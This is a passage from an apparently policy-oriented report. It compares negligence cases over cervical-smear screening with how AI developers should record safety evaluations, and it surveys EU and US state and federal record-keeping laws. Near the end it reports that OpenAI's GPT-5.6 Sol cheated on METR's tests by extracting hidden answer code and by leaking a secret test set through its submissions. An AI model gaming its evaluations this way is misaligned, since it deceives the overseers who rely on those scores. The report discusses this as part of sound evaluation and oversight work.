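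The judge decided Penney's case on the third question. The experts met in December 1998 and agreed that her slide was not normal and showed four or five inflamed groups of cells with visible changes. Nobody argued that the screener could have overlooked them. Experts for the health authority said that no screener in 1993 could have told whether the changes were precancerous or came from harmless inflammation. The judge accepted this and found against the authority because of it, since a screener who could not tell should have passed the slide to a more senior checker. The authority's own expert, Elizabeth Hudson, had agreed in the witness box that screeners should pass on any smear unless they had "absolute confidence" that it was normal.

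The experts disagreed about the first question for Cannon's slide. Her experts saw severe abnormalities, while the authority's experts saw less obvious changes that might have come from inflammation. The judge preferred her experts' evidence and found that the abnormalities should have been clear to a screener in 1992.

Palmer had two slides. An expert for the authority thought the relevant cells on the first, from 1989, were small enough to miss. The judge found that a competent screener would have spotted them and passed the slide on, although he did not accept that the screener should have recognised them as possibly precancerous. On the second, from 1990, the screener had seen the cells, and the experts' opinions ranged from "negative" to a mandatory urgent referral. The appeal judges thought this disagreement itself showed that no primary screener could treat the cells as harmless. Disagreement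 among experts more often helps a defendant, since it suggests that the judgement was hard, but here it counted against the defendant because the screener's job was to pass hard cases on to somebody else.

An official inquiry had found that the Kent laboratory was poorly managed and that its screeners under-diagnosed abnormal smears from at least 1990 to 1994. The judge treated this only as background. A bad laboratory can still read most slides correctly, so poor overall performance doesn't show that it misread a particular slide. Someone suing an AI developer would face the same difficulty if her best evidence were testimony that the company was generally careless about safety.

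*Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reports that the Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared the ruling would demand unattainable accuracy from the national programme. The appeal judges replied that their decision concerned four slides with obvious abnormalities. A woman could not prove negligence merely by showing that she developed cancer after a negative result.

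### Ruth Morrissey's two slides

An Irish court used the same three questions twenty years later. Ruth Morrissey had smears in 2009 and 2012 through CervicalCheck, the national screening programme of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE). Both came back negative, but doctors diagnosed her with cervical cancer in 2014. Reviewers then re-examined both slides and reported that the original results were wrong.

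*In pursuit of absolute confidence* (Reilly, 2020) reports that the High Court judge, Kevin Cross, had no doubt that the 2009 slide contained abnormal gland cells, and found that a reasonably competent screener should have seen them. The 2012 slide also contained abnormal cells, but they were hard to distinguish from normal ones, and a careful screener could have missed them. The second laboratory still lost, because it had not properly tested whether the sample held enough readable cells to support a result.

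A test of an AI model can be inadequate in a similar way. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in twenty, and testers give it three attempts. It will fail all three about 86% of the time. The testers could truthfully report that the model failed every attempt, but three attempts are too few to show that it lacks the ability.

The 2019 ruling alarmed doctors, who read "absolute confidence" as a new legal standard that would make every missed abnormality negligent. In the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020), Chief Justice Frank Clarke held that the ordinary test for clinical negligence still applied. A screener is negligent only if no screener of equal standing and skill, taking ordinary care, would have made the same mistake. Courts treat what such a screener would do as a question of fact and usually answer it with evidence from the profession.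 In this case, the experts had testified that a competent screener does not give an all-clear while any doubt remains.

The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed* reports that Clarke called the doctors' reading of the ruling "demonstrably wrong". He pointed to the 2012 slide, for which the High Court had found that the screener was not negligent in missing the abnormal cells. According to RTÉ, he also conceded that the phrase "absolute confidence" might have caused more confusion than clarity.

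Some of the criticism remained after the appeal. Marie Culliton, speaking for a body that represents laboratory scientists, told Reilly that screeners in Ireland would not call a smear negative if they had doubts, but that no laboratory measurement is absolute. Rob Hendry of Medical Protection said that competent people could differ over a slide even if they all applied a "no doubt" rule. Both points are compatible with the judgment, since the rule concerns what a screener should do when uncertain and does not require her to be right.

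AI testing has no long-established profession to supply such a standard. A court might start with the developer's own safety framework and testing instructions, then hear expert evidence on what other developers did. If the instructions required staff to refer any unclear result to a senior reviewer, the company would struggle to defend an employee's decision to mark one as safe instead. As with the tugboat that had no radio, following common practice is not a complete defence. Under the Irish test, a common practice can still be negligent if it has defects that should be obvious to anybody who thinks about it.

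The Supreme Court of Ireland also held the HSE liable, although private companies had read the slides, because the HSE had taken responsibility for the scheme. Its control over those companies was weak. According to the High Court of Ireland's *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2019), the 2009 slide went to a laboratory in Michigan that was not listed in the contract. CervicalCheck did not know the contractor was using that laboratory, so could not realistically inspect it. Other countries may not impose the same duty on an AI developer that hires outside testers, but the developer will still need to know who ran a test, and where, to account for the result.

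### The audit that CervicalCheck failed to disclose

The second look at Morrissey's slides was part of CervicalCheck's audit of past screening of women who had developed cervical cancer. The programme had her audit results by 2015, but she learned of them only in mid-2018, when she asked whether there had been an error in her case. By then another patient, Vicky Phelan, had brought the audit to public attention through her own case.

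In May 2018 the government appointed Gabriel Scally, a professor of public health, to investigate, and he published his final report that September. Today FM reported that he reviewed the cases of 209 women with false negatives. He found the policy on telling patients "deeply contradictory and unsatisfactory", with "no compelling requirement" for doctors to disclose. According to gov.ie's *About Dr Scally's Report of the Scoping Inquiry*, he accepted that CervicalCheck genuinely wanted to give the women a chance to learn about the audit, but it appeared to have no system for checking whether anyone told them.

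A simple list might have exposed the failure early. With columns for each woman's name, the date her result arrived, who was to tell her and the date of the conversation, it would have had a blank in the last column for every woman who had not been told. An AI developer that rechecks an old evaluation after an incident and finds that the evaluation missed something needs a similar list of the people it has to inform.

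The High Court of Ireland awarded Morrissey and her husband about €2.16 million in total, including €10,000 to Morrissey for the non-disclosure. That sum was nominal because the judge found that the non-disclosure had caused no additional personal injury. But Oireachtas' *Scoping Inquiry into the Cervical Check Screening Programme* (2018) records that the health minister told parliament the failed attempt to disclose the audit had caused the crisis.

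Scally returned to the subject in a final progress report in November 2022. According to The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck* (2022), he told reporters that the audit had been badly designed and that some doctors had at times been "obstructive and callous" when telling women and families about it. He wanted both healthcare professionals and their organisations to have a legal duty of candour. RTÉ reported that he wanted exceptions to be rare and tightly defined, with at least two independent advocates scrutinising every proposal not to disclose.

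The HSE planned that from January 2023 anyone with cervical cancer could request a review, with full disclosure of the findings. Ireland then passed the Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023, which made disclosure compulsory for a list of serious incidents.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once you know it happened. It is a particular danger when an audit covers only slides from women who already have cancer. A reviewer who knows where the slides came from knows that any of them may contain a missed abnormality. She can keep looking until she finds a suspicious group of cells, and may give too little weight to the possibility that it is harmless.

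The original screeners in *Penney* worked under different conditions from the experts who later re-examined the slides. According to the evidence, screeners usually read six to eight slides an hour and did not know which women, if any, would become ill. The experts could concentrate on four slides and discuss them with one another.

The Court of Appeal said that the judge could treat Palmer's later cancer as consistent with her experts' account of what the 1990 slide showed, but not as proof that the screener was negligent. This distinction is sensible because the cancer makes it somewhat more likely that the odd-looking cells were precancerous, but it is poor evidence of whether a careful person could have recognised them in ten minutes.

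Two other re-readings in *Penney* carried little weight because of how they were conducted or recorded. A laboratory in Birmingham had re-examined Cannon's slide in 1996 and also reported it as negative. This might have been powerful evidence for the health authority, but the judge knew nothing about the circumstances and suspected a quick rescreen. Professor Krausz, one of the women's experts, had screeners at his own laboratory examine the slides. Asking working screeners was a good idea because the case was about what screeners should notice, but Krausz acknowledged several deficiencies in the exercise. The trial judge thought it of "fringe relevance" and did not mention it in his judgment.

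### A fair review

A fairer review would put its readers as close as possible to the original screener's position. They would be working screeners rather than professors, and they would read the original slide at an ordinary pace. They would also be blinded to which slide was in dispute, what the first screener reported and what happened to the patient. To keep the disputed slide from standing out, the organisers would mix it with others, mostly from women who stayed well.

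Suppose ten screeners each read the same batch of 50 slides, including the disputed one. If nine flag the disputed slide and they rarely flag the healthy ones, a careful screener should probably have caught it. If only three flag it, seven competent people have made the same mistake as the defendant. If the screeners also flag half of the healthy slides, they have probably guessed that they are in a review, and their flagging of the disputed slide is weak evidence that it should have been caught. Even a well-run exercise probably makes screeners more alert than they are in routine work.

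This exercise addresses the second and third questions from *Penney*. Specialists can take as long as they like and use everything they know to answer the first question, which is what the slide really shows.

The organisers also need to know the standard that applied when the original screening was done. The experts in *Penney* agreed that a competent screener at the time of the trial would have reported Penney's slide as at least borderline, but they disagreed about whether one in 1993 would have. Reviewers cannot unlearn the intervening six years of progress, but they can work from the manuals, training materials and reporting categories that the original screener used.

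### What an AI developer must keep

In a safety evaluation, the questions and the model's unedited answers are the closest equivalent to the slide. A developer that keeps only the score can't recheck the result, just as a laboratory can't if it discards the slide and records only "negative". In the virology example, reviewers who disagreed with the mark of 62 would also need the marking guide to decide whether a careful tester could have given it. A later section lists the full contents of an evaluation record.

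The developer should also keep the checkpoint it tested, with the software and settings needed to run it. Reviewers can then ask the old model new questions to find out whether the first test missed an ability altogether. Pathologists re-examining an old smear cannot do the equivalent, because they cannot take another sample from the same date. If reviewers find a dangerous ability using a technique invented after the original test, they have shown that the model had the ability, but not that the original testers should have found it.

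To judge a decision by the standard of its time, reviewers need the testers' instructions, the version of the safety framework then in force, and some record of the methods competent testers knew about. They also need to know how much time and computing power the testers had. Much of this will seem too obvious to write down at the time because everyone in the office knows it.

Blinding requires comparison cases, so the developer should keep evaluations of other models from the same period, including those that led to no trouble. An organiser could then remove the models' names and ask experienced testers which results crossed the threshold. This will be harder than with slides, because a model's answers may include its name and a tester may recognise a famous incident from the questions. If the developer used another AI model to mark the answers, it should keep that model too, because a newer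 one may have been trained on news reports of the incident.

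## What AI developers are now required to record and keep

A developer could discard much of this material and still comply with AI-specific laws. Laws on frontier models passed by California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report serious incidents. They do not require developers to keep the test questions, the model's answers or the checkpoint. The European Union's AI Act does require documentation of the tests, and developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also document how they decided to release the model.

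The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. In the three states, most apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | What the developer must record or report | When | How long it must keep it | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of the system's operation | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months | National authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
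| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including tests and results; serious incidents for the riskiest models | Since August 2025, with updates | Ten years, through the EU representative of a non-EU developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | A report on each of the riskiest models; evaluations, safeguards and key decisions | Normally by the time of release in the EU | Ten years for most documentation, five for incident files | The AI Office | None of its own |
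| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents | At release; every three months for internal use; within 15 days for incidents | Five years, for redacted information only | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents and internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | From January 2027; within 72 hours for incidents | Five years, for redacted information only | The public; a new state office for incidents and internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
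| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Framework and audits from January 2028; within 72 hours for incidents | Audit report: deployment plus five years; redacted information: five years | The public, with redactions; a state agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Operating logs and model documentation in the EU

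The AI Act's rules on logs apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires its provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A log might help an investigator work out why hiring software put nearly every woman near the bottom of a list, but it does not replace an evaluation record. The six-month minimum is also short, since a court may want the logs as evidence years later.

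These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Safety evaluations come under the separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must write technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

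Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this group. Providers must carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and must document and report serious incidents. An annex also requires providers to describe their evaluation methods, criteria and results in detail.

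Article 53 sets no minimum period for keeping the documentation. However, developers based outside the EU, including American companies, generally have to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Keeping the documentation up to date, as required, can erase evidence of what the developer believed at release. If a tester in the virology example later corrects the model's score from 62 to 51 and the company overwrites the file, the figure that the decision-makers saw is lost. The transparency chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice prevents this by requiring signatories to keep earlier versions.

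The code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a decision record. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. In the virology example, officials could use those outputs to check whether the marking was too lenient.

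The same chapter requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. They also have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. This information does not have to be in one document, but signatories must be able to retrieve it when the AI Office asks.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. A provider that refuses to hand over documents, or supplies misleading ones, risks a fine even if its model has harmed nobody. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the Act, which would be hard to do convincingly without similarly detailed records.

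### California's approach and its imitators

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, explains the reasoning behind it, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents. Both changes would help with verification, but the state would still depend heavily on whatever evidence the companies had chosen to keep.

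Other states have followed California closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York uses the same definition of a frontier model, but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

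The three state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. Much of the harm alleged in chatbot lawsuits, including the suicide in the Carrier case, would therefore fall outside these laws.

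A large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, tests against them and applies safeguards. When it releases a model, the developer publishes a transparency report summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, usually every three months. In the virology example, a paragraph saying that the company tested the model's knowledge of biology and judged it below the threshold might be enough. The public would not learn that two colleagues had disagreed about the score.

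The three laws share one retention duty. A developer may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive passages from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the redacted information for five years. A company that redacts half of a detailed report must therefore keep that half, while one that discloses less by publishing a vague summary without redactions has nothing to keep under this rule.

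The penalties are also weaker than the figures in the table suggest. New York, Illinois and California each list the failures that can lead to a fine, and none of them lists a failure to keep records. The New York and Illinois lists do include failing to publish a required document, making certain false statements and breaking one's own framework. A state attorney general could try to penalize a missing file as one of the listed failures, for example if the developer's framework had promised to keep it.

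### New York's deleted duty to keep test records

New York originally passed a much stronger rule. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a frontier model, "as and when reasonably possible" and in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They also had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

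In the virology example, this rule would have required the developer to keep the questions, the marking guide, the number of attempts and the score of 62. Another team could then have repeated the procedure, but the rule did not expressly cover the checkpoint, so that team might have had no model to test. The rule also covered tests but not decisions, so the company could have discarded its staff's arguments about what the score meant.

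Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that she signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026.

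That amendment removed the duty to record tests in enough detail for someone to repeat them. Section 2 of the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the whole original article with one that closely follows California's law. The new article also drops the duty to keep an unredacted copy of the safety protocol with the dates of every revision, and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, where the original act allowed $10 million, and the limit for each later violation is $3 million instead of $30 million.

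New York's amendments to the RAISE Act deleted the only rule in the three states' laws that required developers to make a detailed record of tests near the time they took place. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the core transparency requirements remain "largely intact" and highlights changes to the law's scope, penalties and start date. That may be a fair summary for a company planning what to publish, but it omits the deletion, which is the most important change for an auditor.

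New York's Department of Financial Services might restore part of the record-keeping duty that was removed. The amended act lets a new office in the department write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A rule requiring developers to keep the evidence behind their published summaries would be a natural use of that power. But developers could object that keeping a private file is neither reporting nor publication, and that the legislature had just removed a similar duty.

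### Illinois's audits

Illinois relies more on outside checks. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with the act's framework and reporting requirements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain how the auditor reached its findings and what kinds of information it reviewed.

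The developer has to keep the full, unredacted report while "a frontier model is deployed" and for five years afterwards. It is unclear which model this refers to, so a company that always has a frontier model on the market might have to keep every audit report indefinitely. A court could instead decide that the legislature meant the models covered by that year's audit.

The more serious gap is that the act requires neither the developer nor the auditor to keep the test results, emails and interview notes the audit relied on. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying for security reasons. An investigator in 2033 might therefore find a report concluding that the developer "substantially complied" in 2028 but have no way to check whether the auditor was right.

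California's AB 1405 requires auditors to retain records for ten years. That would help in a case like this one, since the auditor would have its own file. But an auditor can keep only what it has received or written down, so the developer still needs to preserve the original evidence.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The accord includes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, with deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. The auditor and the board committee would both need records to do their work. Because the accord is not legally enforceable, a company that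 missed the deadlines or kept poor records would face no legal penalty under it.

Congress is considering binding rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July as bill number 9925 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act would require yearly compliance audits of large developers. Licensed verification organisations would continuously review the largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

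The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a bill, would close some of the gaps in state law. It would require both the very largest developers and their verifiers to keep each verification report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The retention duty would support this, because a second team would probably need the original test records.

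Enforcement is uneven. A developer that failed to keep its yearly audit report could face fines of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The bill's fines for breaking the verification rules don't cover the duty to keep reports and supporting materials, which is arguably more important. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance with that duty, but the order would be of little use if the documents had already been deleted.

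Under the bill, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and orders the developer to suspend it, the Secretary must set out the facts and main reasons in writing. A developer's framework would have to describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the provisions on frameworks and audits do not require a similar written statement for each release.

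The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought that related bills could be combined for a vote in December. The office of Lori Trahan, who worked with him on the original draft, said that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Like the pending SAFE AI and MONITOR bills, the act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

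Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to push for frontier model safety rules but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### Does any law require a decision record?

The American laws do not directly require developers to record individual deployment decisions. The nearest provision, which New York and Illinois word almost identically, requires a large developer's framework to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The developer does not have to record what happened when it applied this procedure to a particular model.

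Suppose a framework says, "A safety committee reviews all test results before release." In the virology example, the committee hears both colleagues and approves the model by four votes to three. The developer must follow its published procedure, but neither state's law specifically requires it to record the vote, the objections or the evidence that persuaded the majority.

Other provisions encourage developers to keep such records anyway. An Illinois auditor checking whether the committee met will ask for minutes. In all three states, a developer accused of making a false statement about risk can defend itself by showing that it spoke in good faith and reasonably under the circumstances, which will be easier with a note written at the time. Developers also have to report a serious incident within a fixed period after learning enough to believe it happened, so they may need to prove when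 they learned it.

A developer can also impose the duty on itself. If its framework promises a signed and dated record of every release decision, all three states can fine it for breaking that promise. This gives developers a reason not to make such specific promises.

The EU code is a partial exception because it requires a company to explain in its model report how it decided to proceed, and to keep track of its key decisions. A careful signatory would therefore have much of a decision record. But the code does not specifically require the company to preserve staff objections, and a report written for a regulator may make a close decision look settled. The model report is also required only if the model goes on the EU market. A developer that finishes a model and then withholds it because of its test results may never have to send the AI Office a report, and the American laws would not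 require a transparency report either.

The laws in force mostly produce descriptions of procedures, summaries of results and incident reports. Outsiders can use these documents to catch a company that obviously ignores its published rules. The documents are much less useful for judging whether a particular decision to release was reasonable.

### The debate over a mandatory log

A mandatory log would require developers to record each safety evaluation and deployment decision as it happens. Supporters can point out that regulators may later order a company to publish a better summary or repeat a test, but they cannot recover what the safety committee thought on the day of the vote if nobody wrote it down. Voluntary record-keeping is also likely to fail when the public needs it most, since a company rushing a release has less time to keep records and perhaps more to hide.

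A clear legal duty to keep records would also give missing records more weight as evidence, and plaintiffs would have the starting point the patient had in *Valcin*. Without that duty, an AI developer may be able to argue that it never kept minutes of such meetings, so their absence proves nothing.

Keeping the decision record would take a large developer little staff time, so cost, the most obvious objection, is a weak one here. If the developer makes 30 major deployment decisions a year and spends 20 hours recording each one, the total is 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year, at a company with revenue of more than $500 million. Evaluation records could cost much more, particularly for AI agents that run for days and produce huge logs. The burden would also be greater for a smaller company that trains a frontier model, which is a reason to apply the full duty only to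 large developers.

The worry about premature standards is harder to dismiss. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. If lawmakers had written a detailed form for testing chatbots in 2023, it might have had no place to record an agent attacking other companies' computers during its own evaluation. Vague rules cause problems too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

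New York's original rule avoided some of this trouble because it did not prescribe particular tests or a form. Developers could change their methods as long as the record had "sufficient detail" for another team to follow them. That phrase would certainly have caused arguments, especially over tests whose results vary from run to run. A regulator could have narrowed those arguments with examples, which seems better than deleting the requirement.

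Lawmakers would also have to judge which decisions should be recorded. Developers choose between checkpoints constantly, and requiring a signed record each time would be unreasonable. The New York and Illinois laws offer a sensible starting point because they single out decisions to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. Lawmakers could add decisions to delay, restrict or withhold a model because of its test results.

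Box-ticking is probably the most serious risk. An AI developer could easily produce records as unreliable as the trainee doctors' charts that Berdahl and colleagues checked. Staff could enter "risks considered: yes" on every form and discuss their actual reasons only by phone. Fear of lawsuits would make this more tempting.

A short log with a few free-text answers would be harder to fill in mindlessly than a long checklist. In the virology example, the log might record the score, the threshold, both colleagues' views, the vote and the reason for the choice, with the date and the names of those responsible. An auditor could compare a sample of entries with messages from the same week and interview the people who disagreed. A determined company could still hide its reasoning, but it would have to coordinate several people's accounts.

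## Recording a safety evaluation

A developer can voluntarily keep the kind of test record that New York's deleted rule would have required, and most of the work takes little effort if its testers do it as they go. But they have to set some of the rules before the test starts, because someone who has already seen the score could choose rules to suit it.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. Its testers build 200 tasks, each a small practice network with a secret file hidden in it, and give an AI agent one attempt at each. The company's safety framework sets the capability threshold at 20%. The agent finds the file in 31 of the networks, or 15.5%, which is below the threshold. However, nine of the 169 failures happened because the agent's tools crashed, and the testers have to decide how to handle them.

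### Before the run

A safety evaluation needs a question specific enough to test, such as "Can someone with no training use this model to get into a small company's network that has known, unrepaired weaknesses?" "Can the model hack?" is too vague. With a specific question, a critic can object that nobody is defending the practice networks, or that a real attacker would help the agent when it got stuck. The developer can then address these objections before it has a result to defend.

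The plan should specify whether the model crosses the threshold at exactly 20% or only above 20%, and whether the testers will compare the threshold with the score itself or with the top of the score's uncertainty range.

The scoring rule defines a pass. An agent might reach the secret file by the route the testers intended, by a lucky guess at a password, or because someone left a copy in a public folder. The plan should specify which of these count, how many attempts the agent gets, and who or what scores each attempt.

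Finally, the plan should state when testers may leave out or repeat an attempt. A rule for crashes might be: "Rerun a task once if a tool fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. If it fails again, count a failure. Keep both transcripts." Somebody has to judge whether a crash qualifies, preferably a person who doesn't know the results so far.

Scientists call this preregistration. Developers can fairly object that new models often surprise their testers, and that a rigid plan may measure the wrong thing. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh their evidence as a whole. They suggest that a developer publish in advance the kinds of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise its interpretation. Revisions do little damage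 to the record if the testers date and explain them. A reader who learns that the testers changed the crash rule after 60 tasks, and why, can judge whether the change was reasonable.

### What nine crashes do to the score

The testers in the example had no rule for crashes, so they have three obvious options.

| Treatment of the nine crashes | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 31 of 200 | 15.5% | 11.1% to 21.2% |
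| Exclude them | 31 of 191 | 16.2% | 11.7% to 22.1% |
| Rerun them, and the agent passes all nine | 40 of 200 | 20.0% | 15.0% to 26.1% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of how far chance alone might have moved the score. If p is the share of passes, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96, the interval's two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

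Each treatment is defensible. One reason to count the crashes as failures is that real attackers' tools crash too. Excluding them is fair if they had nothing to do with the difficulty of the tasks. Rerunning is probably best for measuring what the model can do at all. Employees who want to release the model can therefore argue in good faith for 15.5%, and those who want to delay it can do the same for 20%.

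The score of 20% crosses a threshold of "20% or more" but not one of "more than 20%". If the plan had required testers to use the upper end of the interval, the model would have crossed the threshold under all three treatments, because the lowest upper end is 21.2%.

An auditor should be suspicious of nine passes in nine reruns. The agent passed about one in six of the tasks that ran properly, so it would ordinarily pass one or two of the nine, for a total score of 16% or 16.5%. If the nine tasks were as hard as the others, the chance of passing them all is less than one in ten million. Perhaps somebody reran each task until the agent succeeded. Or perhaps the tools crashed because the agent was deep in a network and copying a huge amount of data, in which case the crashes interrupted some of its best attempts. Transcripts of the original attempts, if the testers kept them, would help distinguish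 these explanations.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A real evaluation produced a far wider range. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, reported on its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

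GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set.

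METR's standard rule is to count attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

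METR published all three figures and said that none of them was a robust measurement. Its standard rule let readers see which estimate it would normally have reported, and that it hadn't chosen 11.3 hours for being reassuring. But following a rule consistently doesn't make the number meaningful. A model that steals the answer to a hard programming task has shown some skill, but it hasn't shown that it can do the task, so neither "failure" nor "success" describes this well.

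METR also judged that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A later reader would need that evidence too, because they could not understand the conclusion from the time-horizon results alone.

### During the run

A product name does not identify exactly which model was tested. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its usual safeguards. The two could easily behave differently on a dangerous task. Testers should record the exact checkpoint, the standing instructions it received, and which filters were on. They should also record settings such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's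 word choices are.

They also need the full text of the prompts, since small differences in wording or format can change the result. METR thinks the wording of its tasks may have influenced how often models cheated. Reed and colleagues give an example from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

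Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model may have but not readily show. Besides removing its training to refuse, testers might rewrite its instructions, give it better tools or let it think for longer. In the network example, the record might state that two engineers spent three weeks on the agent, tried 14 sets of instructions on separate practice tasks and used the best one. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether 15.5% is close to the model's limit or the result of little effort. Noting what the engineers had no time to try is just as useful.

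The transcript of each attempt should contain everything the agent wrote, every command it ran and every reply from its tools. If the developer can see the model's private reasoning, it should save that too. The record should also give the cause of each failure, such as a refusal or a time limit, since an agent that ran out of time might have succeeded with another hour.

### A log format in use

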